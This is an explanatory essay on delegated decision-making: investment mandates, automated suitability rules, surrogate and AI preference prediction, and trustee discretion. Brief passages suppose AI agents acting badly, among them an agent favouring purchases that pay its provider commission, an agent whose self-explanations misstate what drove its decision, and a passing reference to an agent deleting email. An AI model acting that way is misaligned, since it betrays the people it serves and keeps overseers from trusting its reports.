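A client and manager can still disagree about a target that is written down as a number. Mercury Asset Management ran £1 billion of Unilever's £4 billion pension fund. According to The Irish Times' *Pension fund test case in court*, Mercury undertook to beat a benchmark index by 1 percent and to fall no more than 3 percent below it in any one year. The NZ Herald reported that Unilever set these terms in late 1996 to control risk. From January 1997 to March 1998, the fund fell 10.5 percent behind the benchmark.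 Unilever dismissed Mercury and later sued for £130 million.

The case reached the High Court in London in 2001. Unilever accused Mercury of failing to control the risks taken by Alistair Lennard, who managed the British shares. Unilever's barrister called him a "wild card" whose choices made extreme results more likely in either direction. Lennard denied taking too much risk.

Merrill Lynch, which had bought Mercury, blamed unpredictable markets and denied that the targets were binding. Its lawyers argued that the records of trustees' meetings never mentioned a downside tolerance. The judge suggested that under the agreement "the concept of a target was a pretty nebulous one", according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on pensions. Unilever's own supervision was also criticised. *Unilever fund chief 'ignored warnings'* (Griffiths, 2001) says that the fund's chief investment officer, Wendy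 Mayall, faced questions about why she had not reacted to a report of poor performance more than a year before the dismissal.

The parties settled during the trial, in December 2001. Merrill admitted no liability and did not disclose the amount, which PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001) put at around £70 million. No court ruled on whether the target and tolerance were binding. The law firm CMS later found only one similar claim that had reportedly recovered money. The Sainsbury's pension fund brought that claim, and Mercury settled it out of court too. The case is therefore weak evidence that a client can enforce a performance target.

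A tolerance measured against a benchmark also does little to protect someone who fears losing money. If the index fell 20 percent, a manager who lost 22 percent would still be within a 3 percent tolerance. A manager can also make money and still fall outside the tolerance. Merrill claimed to have made the Unilever fund more than £200 million during the period in dispute.

Ruth can avoid some of this trouble by writing down what kind of commitment each number represents. The 5.2 percent return is a forecast that the manager does not promise to meet. The 33 percent ceiling on shares is binding, because the manager can always sell. The manager cannot guarantee that losses will stay within the limit, because they depend on the market as well as the mix. If bonds fell 5 percent in the same year that shares fell 30 percent, Ruth would lose $72,600, or 12.1 percent, even if the manager had followed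 every rule. Her statement therefore makes the manager responsible for holding a mix that passes a defined test. She should also state what happens if the actual loss passes 10 percent, such as a call within five working days and no sale of shares until she has decided how to respond.

### Whether portfolios follow the client or the adviser

A manager can fill in a client's file carefully and then ignore it. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2017) used Canadian records to study how far advisers tailor portfolios. The sample covered more than 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, with transactions from 1999 to 2012 (Alpha Architect, *Retail Financial Advice*, 2017). The records included the clients' risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, occupation and financial knowledge.

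If advisers tailored their advice, these facts should largely explain how much risk each client took. In the 2017 version, the adviser's identity explained considerably more. It also explained more of the clients' home bias, their preference for investments from their own country. The way advisers invested their own money strongly predicted their clients' investments.

Clients may seek out advisers who think like them, which could produce the same pattern. Foerster and colleagues checked for this by controlling for each client's fixed characteristics, so that the evidence came from clients who had dealt with more than one adviser. They found that the adviser still mattered. This does not prove that the portfolios were unsuitable, since one standard mix may suit many people. But advised portfolios cost 2.5 percent a year, 1.5 percentage points more than life-cycle funds, which adjust their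 mix to the investor's age. At 2.5 percent, Ruth would pay $15,000 a year instead of $3,000, and would need a return of 9 percent instead of 7 to preserve her portfolio's real value.

The UK now openly permits less tailoring for people who would otherwise get no advice. Since April 2026, firms with permission have been able to offer "targeted support", ready-made suggestions for groups of similar consumers. Mondaq's *FCA PS25/22* cites an estimate by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that fewer than one in ten people get regulated financial advice.

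The Canadian advisers averaged about 98 clients each, so one adviser's preference for shares could affect only a limited number of people. A single AI model could give the same slanted advice to millions. But the model is also much easier to test, because a firm can give it Ruth's answers twice, changing only her loss limit from 10 percent to 25 percent, and see whether the recommended portfolio changes. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA lists as good practice testing outcomes across consumers with different characteristics.

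### Who answers for an automated assessment

Under Article 54(1), an investment firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for the suitability assessment, for decisions to trade as well as recommendations. Without this rule, a firm could answer Ruth's complaint by blaming a questionnaire bought from a supplier with whom she has no contract, even though the firm chose the questionnaire, can test it and has money to compensate her. Article 54 also requires the firm to identify the limitations of its risk-profiling tools and actively mitigate them. In the United States, the SEC holds robo-advisers to the same fiduciary duty as human advisers.

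Regulators have applied these rules to newer AI systems without changing the principle. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2024) published guidance for investment firms using AI under MiFID II. Verdict quotes ESMA's position that management bodies are responsible for decisions "irrespective of whether those decisions are taken by people or AI-based tools". ESMA's *Attribution of investment advice in split or system-supported workflows* (2026) records a question, received in March 2026, about who has "advised" the client when one employee recommends an investment and a partly automated system assesses its suitability. ESMA rejected the question, but under Article 54 the firm is responsible for the assessment either way.

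The FCA took a similar line in October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice without proposing new rules. It had found that some firms deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance, so nobody had a clear way to challenge decisions when problems appeared. In November it issued guidance on AI agents. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they build or buy it, and must show they understand how much autonomy it has.

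For now, that autonomy is usually limited. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The rule on responsibility has been tested less where AI agents trade on their own.

It also applies only to regulated firms. Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) points out that a general-purpose AI assistant will ask about a user's income, age and attitude to risk, then tailor its answer to them. A regulated firm giving the same answer might have to assess suitability, keep records and offer a route to compensation, but the assistant's provider usually has none of these duties. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that 80 percent of investors aged 18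 to 40 with little experience have used AI to help with their investments. Only 40 percent of consumers, however, know that they have no recourse if they act on such advice.

According to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*, the FCA warned in November that a provider whose AI agent offers regulated services is not exempt just because it calls itself a technology company. A provider whose AI agent managed Ruth's portfolio in the UK would probably need authorization, and would then owe her a suitability assessment. If a general-purpose assistant told her to put 75 percent of her money in shares and she placed the trades herself, she might have nobody to hold responsible. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the boundary of regulated advice may eventually have to move, but that the FCA could not decide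 this alone.

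## Deciding for a principal who has lost capacity

Ruth can tell an investment manager which of her aims matters most. If she loses capacity, Daniel will have to decide such things for her, and he could use either of two standards. Under substituted judgment, he would decide as Ruth would have decided. Under best interests, he would decide by what is good for her, either as an outsider would judge it or, in some laws, with weight given to her own wishes.

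The argument for substituted judgment is that capable adults are free to make choices others think foolish, and illness should not take that freedom away. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides the standard into a question of fact (what would this person have chosen in the present circumstances?) and a moral claim that others should carry out that choice. Much of the difficulty lies in the question of fact, because answering it takes evidence, and without evidence Daniel may mistake his own wishes for Ruth's.

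The best-interests standard works even for someone who never expressed a view. It also lets Daniel respond to Ruth as she is now, with any new pleasures and fears. But it can override the values she held before she lost capacity. A decision-maker who values safety might choose the safest room available for a woman who took risks all her life.

### How laws combine the two standards

Under section 114(a)(1) of the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, Daniel has a fixed duty to put Ruth's known expectations ahead of her best interest. NCCUSL links this order to a preference for substituted judgment, which it says better protects an incapacitated person's self-determination. Ruth does not have to write her expectations down, but NCCUSL advises her to do so if an outsider might think them bad for her, because someone may later challenge Daniel's conduct in court.

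Whitton (2013), the act's reporter, warns in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest* that written expectations may become "frozen in time" and stop an agent from responding to new circumstances. Whitton also describes Douglas, who names his wife as his agent and their eldest son as her successor. The wife needs no written guidance because the couple have always made financial decisions together. But they have kept those decisions private, so the son does not know how much help each child has received. If he takes over, he may have to decide based on his father's best interest, even though his father held firm views.

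Daniel's duty under section 114(b)(6) to preserve Ruth's estate plan also applies only if preserving it is consistent with her best interest. The relevant factors include her property, her foreseeable needs, taxes and her eligibility for public benefits. Ruth's care therefore comes before her children's inheritance. If Daniel acts in good faith when he spends money that Claire expected to inherit, he is not liable to her for failing to preserve the plan.

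England and Wales use best interests alone, but section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 builds much of substituted judgment into that test. Whoever decides for Ruth must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, particularly any relevant statement she wrote while she had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court explained that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. The Act sets no fixed weight for her wishes, though, so two careful people could consider the same facts and reach opposite decisions.

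Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities calls for respect for a person's "rights, will and preferences". In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that decisions for adults should no longer rest on their best interests. If a serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, the committee would have decisions rest on the best interpretation of their will and preferences.

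Critics reply that somebody still has to do the interpreting, so the person still has a substitute decision-maker under another name. The psychiatrist George Szmukler adds that someone's will, meaning their settled values, can conflict with the preferences they express on a particular day, and he would generally give priority to the will. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

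### Whether Ruth should stay at home

Suppose Ruth develops dementia at 74 and needs someone with her day and night. She always said she would stay at home whatever it cost. Care at home would cost $185,000 a year, compared with $90,000 in a care home.

| | At home | In a care home |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $185,000 | $90,000 |
| Yearly draw on savings, after her pension | $155,000 | $60,000 |
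| How long $620,000 of savings would last | 4 years | About 10 years |
| How long savings and the $400,000 house would last | 4 years at home, then almost 7 in a care home | 17 years |

These figures assume that her investments only keep pace with inflation and costs.

Substituted judgment favors staying at home if Ruth understood what she was choosing when she said "whatever it costs". If she said it after watching a friend spend everything on home care, that would be good evidence that she did. If she said it at 60, with a cleaner and a stairlift in mind, Daniel has to ask what she would have thought of moving at 78 with no savings left.

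Judged purely from outside, the care home is probably in her best interests, because it offers her 17 years of secure care. That could change if her doctors expected her to live for three years, because her savings would then cover home care for the rest of her life, and moving her would mainly protect her heirs.

Daniel knows what Ruth expects, and the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* requires him to follow her expectation if it is reasonable. The act does not define "reasonable". A wish is not unreasonable just because it is expensive, so he should pay for home care while Ruth can afford it. He should also plan for when she no longer can.

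An English decision-maker would have more freedom to compromise, for example by trying home care for a year and watching how Ruth responds. Article 12 also supports keeping her at home, but her present wishes may be hard to interpret. People with dementia sometimes ask to "go home" when they are already there. If Ruth does this, taking her words literally would be a poor interpretation of her will.

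Daniel also has a financial interest in moving Ruth to the care home. If she died after four years, the care home would leave her heirs $380,000 more than home care would. If her will divides everything equally between Daniel and Claire, his share of the difference would be $190,000. Claire has the same interest, so her agreement would not show that the move was right for their mother.

Ruth could have made this easier with a more precise statement, much as a settlor guides trustees in a letter of wishes. She might ask to stay at home until her savings fall to $200,000. That would give her almost three years at home, and her remaining savings and the house would then pay for ten years in a care home. An AI agent paying her carers could watch for that figure and warn Daniel in time. If its only instruction were "whatever it costs", it might keep paying until the account was empty.

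### How well relatives predict

Most of the evidence on how well relatives predict someone's wishes comes from medicine. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide for patients without capacity. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately predicted their answers.

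The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy either. More than 90 percent of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well Daniel would predict Ruth's wishes about her house and savings.

When almost all patients want the same thing, surrogates can predict their choices accurately without knowing anything about them. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), surrogates correctly predicted 96 percent of patients' choices between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. But 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better.

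Later research found similar results. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and found that accuracy varied widely, with a median of 71 percent. One study in their review resembles Ruth's case. Relatives of people with cognitive impairment correctly predicted the person's preference about residential care 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for relatives of people without it.

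The review also includes mixed evidence on whether talking about a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. Two studies linked earlier discussions to better predictions, but a study of 2,750 pairs found that no type of planning reduced errors. In a trial with 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Ruth and Daniel might therefore gain more from visiting a care home together than from another general talk about her wishes.

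People also overestimate what they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 older Swiss people believed about their partners' end-of-life wishes with the partners' own answers. More than 80 percent thought they knew these wishes rather or very well, but 35 to 81 percent answered correctly, depending on the question. Many of the errors were about degree. On average, people matched their partner's exact rating on 5.1 of 11 questions, but knew whether the matter was important to their partner on 8.6. Daniel may likewise know that Ruth cares about staying at home, but not how much she would give up for it.

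### Predicting a person's wishes with AI

A simple rule can predict which treatments patients would want about as well as their surrogates can. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 percent of the same cases. These cases were probably easier to predict than average.

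In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor". *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes their plan to survey large numbers of people and link their treatment choices to characteristics such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that its predictions would be based on what similar people want, not on the patient's own reasons.

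In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing to train a language model further on material by or about the patient, such as their own writing. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they acknowledge that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

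*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. The models were up to 70.6 percent accurate and beat the people's own partners. The models' advantage over always guessing "yes" may be modest, however, because 63.3 percent of Meier's respondents, who took part in the same survey program, wanted resuscitation.

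*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4, a model released in 2023, on choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects and out-of-pocket cost. Given 28 of each patient's earlier choices, GPT-4 predicted about 70 percent of new ones correctly. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a test on kidney transplants, accuracy rose from 75.5 percent with one earlier choice to 80 percent with five. Both tests used synthetic patients whose choices the researchers had generated from real patients' answers, and real people may be less consistent.

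In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI proxy to represent them in planning future care. The study reported 86.7 percent agreement with the proxy. The sample is very small, and people may accept a fluent answer they would not have given unprompted.

### Objections to the predictors

Before Starke built his own predictor, he and Ralf Jox argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding their personal reasons, which comes from knowing them and their history. They also warned that a language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question. Earp and colleagues reply that wording influences people too, and that only experiments can show whether people or models are more reliable. The problem is more serious when the person asking stands to inherit. Daniel could try several wordings and show Claire only the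 answer that favored the care home. Ruth could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that personalized predictors face the dilemma in its title. If Ruth's emails explain what she wants, Daniel can read them himself, and if they are all about gardening, they give a model little evidence of what she wants. The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, which is that a model might find a consistent pattern in thousands of messages that Daniel would never have time to read. But he would still need to see the messages behind a prediction before relying on it.

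Preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30 percent changed unpredictably. A model trained on what Ruth wrote before her illness may describe her old wishes well but not reflect that she now enjoys company and is frightened at home. Relatives could miss such a change too, but Daniel can visit her and see how she is.

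Nobody can fully check a prediction of a patient's wishes once the patient can no longer answer. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing capacity and asking them again if they recover.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using tools that predict what a patient would want, and the other five said they decided by the patient's best interests. But many thought that surrogates should control how the decision is made, and some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to deny expensive care.

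A forecast also has limited legal value under section 114(a)(1). Daniel must follow expectations that he "actually" knows, and a prediction that is right 70 percent of the time hardly gives him that knowledge. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that would avoid this problem. While the patient still has capacity, the predictor would draft an advance directive that the patient can correct and approve. An AI agent that has handled Ruth's bills could do the same for her finances. It could ask whether she would still choose home care if her savings would run out in four years, and send her answer to Daniel.

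## Guiding and reviewing a trustee's discretion

Daniel must follow Ruth's known expectations, but a trustee may have nothing so specific to follow, because many settlors let the trustee decide who receives money and when. Suppose the late father of Claire and Daniel left $500,000 in a trust for them, with a trust company as trustee. Claire, who earns $60,000 a year as a pastry chef, asks the trustee for $40,000 to open a bakery. The trustee's answer depends first on the distribution terms, the part of the trust document that governs payments.

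| Wording | What the trustee decides | Claire's request for $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay Claire $20,000 a year" | Nothing about the amount | No, but she can save two years' payments |
| "Pay what Claire needs for her health, education, maintenance and support" | What she needs | Probably no |
| "Pay what would benefit Claire" | What would be good for her | Possibly yes |
| "Pay Claire or Daniel as much or as little as the trustee sees fit, in its absolute discretion" | Whether to pay, whom and how much | Possibly yes, but she cannot insist |

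A fixed payment is easy to enforce but doesn't change with circumstances. Claire would receive $20,000 a year whether she needed nothing or needed surgery. An ascertainable standard, such as the one in the second row, is a test definite enough for a court to apply. If Claire needed an $8,000 operation that she couldn't afford and the trustee refused to pay, a court could order the payment. Under absolute discretion, she could usually insist only that the trustee consider her request properly.

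### Why tax law made one formula common

American lawyers favor the words "health, education, maintenance and support" because of section 2041 of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute. The section covers people who can pay trust property to themselves, their creditors, their estate or their estate's creditors, which tax lawyers call a general power of appointment. If someone still has this power at death, the property counts as part of their taxable estate under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007).

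If the father had made Claire the trustee and let her pay herself whatever she liked, the whole $500,000 would count as part of her estate when she died, even if she had never taken a dollar. At the top rate of 40 percent, the tax on it could be $200,000. Few families would owe this in 2026, when the first $15 million of an estate is exempt, but in 2001 the exemption was only $675,000.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska's *Best v. U.S* (1995) sets out the exception that lawyers rely on. A power is not general if an ascertainable standard confines the payments to what the holder needs for health, education, support or maintenance. Small changes in wording can lose the exception. LexPlug's *Hyde v. United States Case Brief* describes a 1996 decision that payments "necessary and desirable" in the holder's sole discretion were too broad, even if state law required the holder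 to act in good faith. "Comfort" is a borderline word. According to LexPlug's *Estate of Vissering v. Commissioner*, an appeals court accepted it in 1993 because the document also used "required" and "continued", which tied payments to the beneficiary's accustomed standard of living.

"Happiness" is harder to measure. In 1943 the US Supreme Court considered a will that let a trustee spend capital on a widow's comfort and happiness before the rest went to charity. The estate wanted a tax deduction for the charities' share, but nobody could calculate how much the trustee would spend on the widow's happiness. The court explained that no "fixed standard based on the widow's prior way of life" limited the spending (*Merchants Nat Bank of Boston v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, vLex).

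State laws now protect families from careless drafting. Section 814 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, generally restricts trustees who are also beneficiaries to an ascertainable standard when they pay themselves, unless the settlor expressly provides otherwise. Maryland's version, which Counsel Stack publishes, refers directly to the federal tax definition of that standard. An IRS ruling describes a similar state law, under which the settlor must expressly mention the statute to give a trustee-beneficiary a broader power.

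The tax danger arises when someone who can receive the money also controls the payments. Claire's father chose a trust company that is not a beneficiary, so he could have given it absolute discretion without this risk. If his lawyer copied the formula out of habit, it restricts the trustee and saves no tax. Greenleaf Trust calls the formula commonplace but points out that its purpose in the tax code differs from its purpose in state trust law. For example, under the federal regulations it does not matter whether Claire must use up her own income first. The trust document should specify whether she must, because the trustee needs to know this when deciding whether to pay her rent.

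### Claire's bakery

Under the ascertainable standard, the trustee should probably refuse the $40,000, because Claire's salary already supports her and the bakery is an opportunity rather than a need. If the trustee paid anyway, Daniel could ask a court to make the trustee restore the money to the fund.

She would have a better argument if she had lost her job and the bakery were her most realistic way of earning a living, because the start-up money might then count as support. She could also ask instead for a $12,000 course in running a business, which would probably count as education. If she were out of work, $28,000 for a year's rent and food would probably count as support. She would then have received $40,000 without the trustee paying for the bakery directly.

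Under absolute discretion, the trustee could pay the $40,000, lend it, pay $15,000 toward equipment or refuse, but it must consider Claire's request properly. It should look at her business plan and savings, how much the payment would leave for Daniel, and what their father wanted.

An AI agent could apply some parts of an ascertainable standard well. For example, it could recognize that a tuition bill falls under "education". It would have more trouble deciding whether funding a bakery counts as "support", because that depends on Claire's other prospects. It would be sensible to have the agent pay the college and send the bakery request to a person.

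### Letters of wishes

Absolute discretion gives the trustee no guidance on what the settlor hoped for, so many settlors also write a letter of wishes, which trustees should consider but need not follow. The English judge Briggs (2008), in *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor*, gave two reasons why settlors combine broad discretion with such a letter. The trustees can respond to changes the settlor did not foresee, and the settlor can tell them things in confidence that might hurt the family if they appeared in the trust document.

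Suppose the father wrote, "I would rather Claire did not use the money for a business, because her last one failed." Since then, she has spent six years managing a profitable bakery for someone else. If his words were binding, the trustee would have to refuse her unless someone got the trust's terms changed. Because they are only a wish, the trustee can consider whether his reason still applies. Parklane Plowden's *Letters of Wishes* (2025) notes that these letters usually state they are non-binding.

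The trustee must still take the letter seriously. Lord Walker (2013), in *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, explained that a settlor's wishes are always relevant but must not displace the trustees' own judgment. He suspected that some offshore trustees came close to seeing their essential duty as "unquestioning obedience to the settlor's wishes". Lawyers usually call this UK Supreme Court judgment *Pitt v Holt*, after the other appeal decided with it.

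The National Archives' *Nathan James Smith & Ors v Ian Patrick Campbell & Ors* concerns a man who gave his trustees broad powers, then wrote them a detailed letter setting out his vision for the future of a business called Millpledge. A trustee could easily read such a letter as a plan to carry out. A settlor who wants a veto over the sale of a business should put it in the trust document, perhaps by giving the veto to a trust protector.

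Having no letter of wishes can be worse. In *Ashley Dawson-Damer v Grampian Trust Company Ltd and another* (Burrows and Rose, 2025), the courts had to decide what the settlor of a Bahamian family trust had wanted in 1992. The settlor was a company, and all three of its directors had died. After a 21-day trial, the judge inferred from witnesses and old documents that the fund was mainly for the next generation. The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from the Bahamas, accepted this finding because a settlor can express wishes informally. A one-page letter signed by the directors in 1992 could have avoided much of the argument.

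### How guidance goes wrong

In 1992 Andrew Barr put his interest in an engineering company into a trust run by Abacus, an Isle of Man trust company. He was entitled to the income for life, but Abacus could give the fund to other beneficiaries. Barr wanted 40 percent of it to go into new trusts for his sons and their families. He told his contact at an accounting firm, who passed the figure on as 60 percent, and Abacus signed a deed for 60 percent. According to Walker, the mistake was discovered four months later, but nobody tried to correct it until 2002.

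Lightman (2003), in *Abacus Trust Company (Isle of Man) v Barr*, held that Abacus had breached its duty by failing to find out what Barr really wanted. The deed was "voidable", meaning it remained valid unless the court set it aside. Taxation's *Another Abacus case* (2003) reports that the sons had already received substantial distributions, which made the deed difficult to undo, and that the judge left the parties to agree whether to cancel it and on what terms.

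Lightman held that trustees who take proper care to get the relevant information do not breach their duty just because the information turns out to be wrong. Abacus lost on this point because the accountant had acted as Abacus's agent. Abacus could have protected everyone by sending Barr a one-line letter asking him to confirm the 60 percent figure.

Trustees can also fail by treating every request as an order. In *Turner v Turner* (1984), a farmer chose family friends as trustees. They signed whatever he gave them and thought reading the documents would intrude on his affairs. The court treated their supposed decisions as void because they had not made any themselves.

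An AI agent that keeps notes on a user's preferences can make all of these mistakes. Suppose Ruth mentions that she prefers morning flights. If her AI agent treats the note as a command, it may pay $600 for a morning flight when an afternoon one costs $250. If it ignores the note, it may book her an 11 p.m. flight to save $20. It may also record her preference wrongly, as the accountant did with Barr's.

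A trustee knows that a letter of wishes is guidance and that the trust document is binding. A preference file often mixes strict bans with passing remarks, so the AI agent has to guess which is which. Ruth could label each entry as a rule or a wish, with the date and her reason. The agent could then infer from "I prefer mornings because I get tired" that an early afternoon flight is acceptable but a late-night one is not. The agent could also read each new note back to her to confirm it. Strict rules belong in permission settings as well, as Summer Yue's deleted email showed.

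### What a court will review

If the trustee has absolute discretion and refuses Claire's request, a judge could not overturn the decision just because the judge agreed with her that the bakery is an excellent idea. Section 50 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American law, allows courts to interfere with a trustee's discretion over benefits only to prevent misinterpretation or abuse. Section 87 applies the abuse test to trustees' discretionary powers generally.

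No wording makes a trustee's discretion unlimited. Under section 814 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee with "absolute", "sole" or "uncontrolled" discretion must still act in good faith, follow the terms and purposes of the trust, and respect the interests of the beneficiaries. English courts apply similar limits.

A trustee must also use a power for its proper purpose. Walker gives the example of *Re Pauling*, in which trustees had a power to pay capital for the benefit of young adults but used it to fund their parents' living expenses. The payments appeared to be within the power, but the power was meant to benefit the children.

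A trustee must consider relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. In *Klug v Klug* (1918), a trustee refused to agree to a payment to her daughter because she disapproved of the daughter's husband. The court overrode her because she had not considered whether the payment would be good for her daughter. Claire could make the same complaint if the trust company refused her a payment because its manager disliked her fiancé.

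The decision must also be one that a reasonable trustee could reach. One trustee might reasonably refuse Claire the $40,000 because most of her savings would be at risk too, while another might reasonably pay because she has a good record of running a bakery. No reasonable trustee would put the whole $500,000 into the bakery without reading her accounts.

*Pitt v Holt* shows how far courts will review the way trustees reach a decision, as well as the result. Patricia Pitt managed her husband's property after he suffered serious head injuries in a road accident. On a financial firm's advice, she put his £1.2 million compensation into a trust. The firm's report did not mention inheritance tax, and the trust led to an immediate bill of about £100,000. The trust would have avoided this bill if its terms had reserved at least half of any money paid out during his lifetime for his benefit.

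The Supreme Court held that she had not breached her duty, because she had taken apparently competent advice and followed it. Walker said that a trustee's failure must be serious enough to amount to a breach of duty, not merely short of the highest standards. If the court had judged her only by the tax bill, few relatives would dare to take on this work. But under this rule, a beneficiary who suffers a large loss from bad advice may have to pursue the adviser instead. In her case, the court still set the trust aside under the separate law of mistake.

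Even proving a breach may not help. In the Bahamian case, the trustee moved about 98 percent of the fund, worth US$402 million, into new trusts that excluded Ashley Dawson-Damer, a widow in the family. Burrows and Rose found that the trustee had breached its duty because it lacked up-to-date information about her finances and wishes. The trial judge had criticized the trustee for relying on old information from hostile sources, who were relying on newspaper reports.

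But the Privy Council let the transfers stand. She was already very wealthy, the settlor had wanted the fund mainly for the next generation, and the trustee had left 2 percent as a safety net for her. She could not show that a properly informed trustee would, or even might, have acted differently.

Lawyers disagree about which of the two tests should apply. The legal scholar Graham Virgo prefers "might", because a beneficiary whom the trustees failed to consider properly will find it very hard to prove what they would have done. Francis Ng prefers "would", partly because it is clearer. In *Pitt v Holt*, Walker refused to fix either test and left courts free to look for the best practical solution. This flexibility makes sense when undoing a decision would hurt other people, but it leaves Claire unsure whether a lawsuit is worth the cost.

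### Testing an AI agent's choice

Suppose the trust company used an AI agent to decide on small requests, and it refused Claire $4,000 for a professional mixer. To review the refusal in the same way, someone would need to know:

- which instructions, permissions and preference notes applied on that day;
- what information the AI agent looked up, how old it was, and what else was available to it;
- which options it could have chosen, such as a loan;
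- the exact version and settings of the model.

The first two items would show whether the AI agent had acted within its authority and used relevant information. If it relied on Claire's salary from three years ago, for example, it made the same kind of mistake as the Bahamian trustee. To find the range of reasonable answers, the reviewer could give the file to ten experienced trustees. If four of them would have refused, it would be hard to call a refusal unreasonable.

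Good faith is harder to apply to an AI agent, because a court judges a trustee's honesty and motives, and nobody knows how to do that for a program. The reviewer could instead test for the effects of a bad motive. If the agent approved a mixer from a shop that pays commission to the agent's provider but refused the same mixer from another shop, the commission is a likely explanation.

A reviewer could also test an AI agent in a way that no court can test a trustee, by running the request 100 times with the old salary and 100 times with the new one. If it refused 97 times with the old figure and 96 times with the new one, using the old figure probably made no difference. If refusals fell from 97 to 55, Claire could show that up-to-date information might well have changed the answer. With a trustee, courts usually have to infer whether it would have.

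The experiment works only if the provider has kept the old model and the trust company has kept the information it used. The AI agent's own explanation would be a poor substitute because it may not describe what produced the decision.

### Why trustees may keep their reasons private

Claire may not be able to find out why a human trustee refused her. For more than 150 years, English law has let trustees withhold their reasons for discretionary decisions. If they do give reasons, a court can examine those reasons, so a cautious trustee has a good motive to give none.

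Briggs defended this privacy as a benefit to the family. Trustees can ask about a beneficiary's illness or debts without other relatives finding out. They are less likely to face expensive lawsuits from disappointed beneficiaries, and suitable people are more willing to serve unpaid. He held that a letter of wishes is normally confidential too, because it exists to help trustees make these private decisions. Trustees may show it to beneficiaries if they think doing so would serve the beneficiaries and the good administration of the trust.

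In *Breakspear v Ackland*, three of Basil Dunning's children asked to see the letter he had written to the trustees in 1995. They had not learned of the trust until 2005, more than two years after he died. The trustees refused, partly because they feared a family quarrel. Because they had given this reason, the judge, Briggs, could test it. He read the letter privately and found their refusal reasonable. He still decided that the children should see it, because the trustees planned to ask a court to approve their final division of the fund, and the children could not argue fairly about that division without knowing what their father had asked for. If the trustees had not intended to seek approval, he would have upheld the refusal.

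Critics think this leaves beneficiaries with too little information. Underhill and Hayton, a leading textbook on trusts, argues that beneficiaries cannot hold trustees to account without knowing what the settlor wanted. Briggs replied that beneficiaries are entitled to honest and fair decisions, not to an inquiry into whether each decision was correct. That answer is weaker when a beneficiary suspects the trustees overlooked something relevant, because courts can review a decision on that ground and the evidence is usually in the trustees' files. Claire might have to sue to get the documents she needs to judge whether suing is worthwhile, and English courts discourage claims brought only to look for evidence.

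Other courts have weighed disclosure against confidentiality differently. A New Zealand judge suggested that trustees should normally disclose letters of wishes unless they can justify keeping them confidential, while a Jersey court started from a strong presumption against disclosure.

Secrecy can also leave a false accusation uncorrected. Suppose the father's letter falsely said that Daniel gambled, and the trustee therefore paid him nothing. Daniel couldn't correct a claim he had never seen. Briggs used a similar example to explain why he doubted that settlors should be able to forbid trustees from disclosing their letters.

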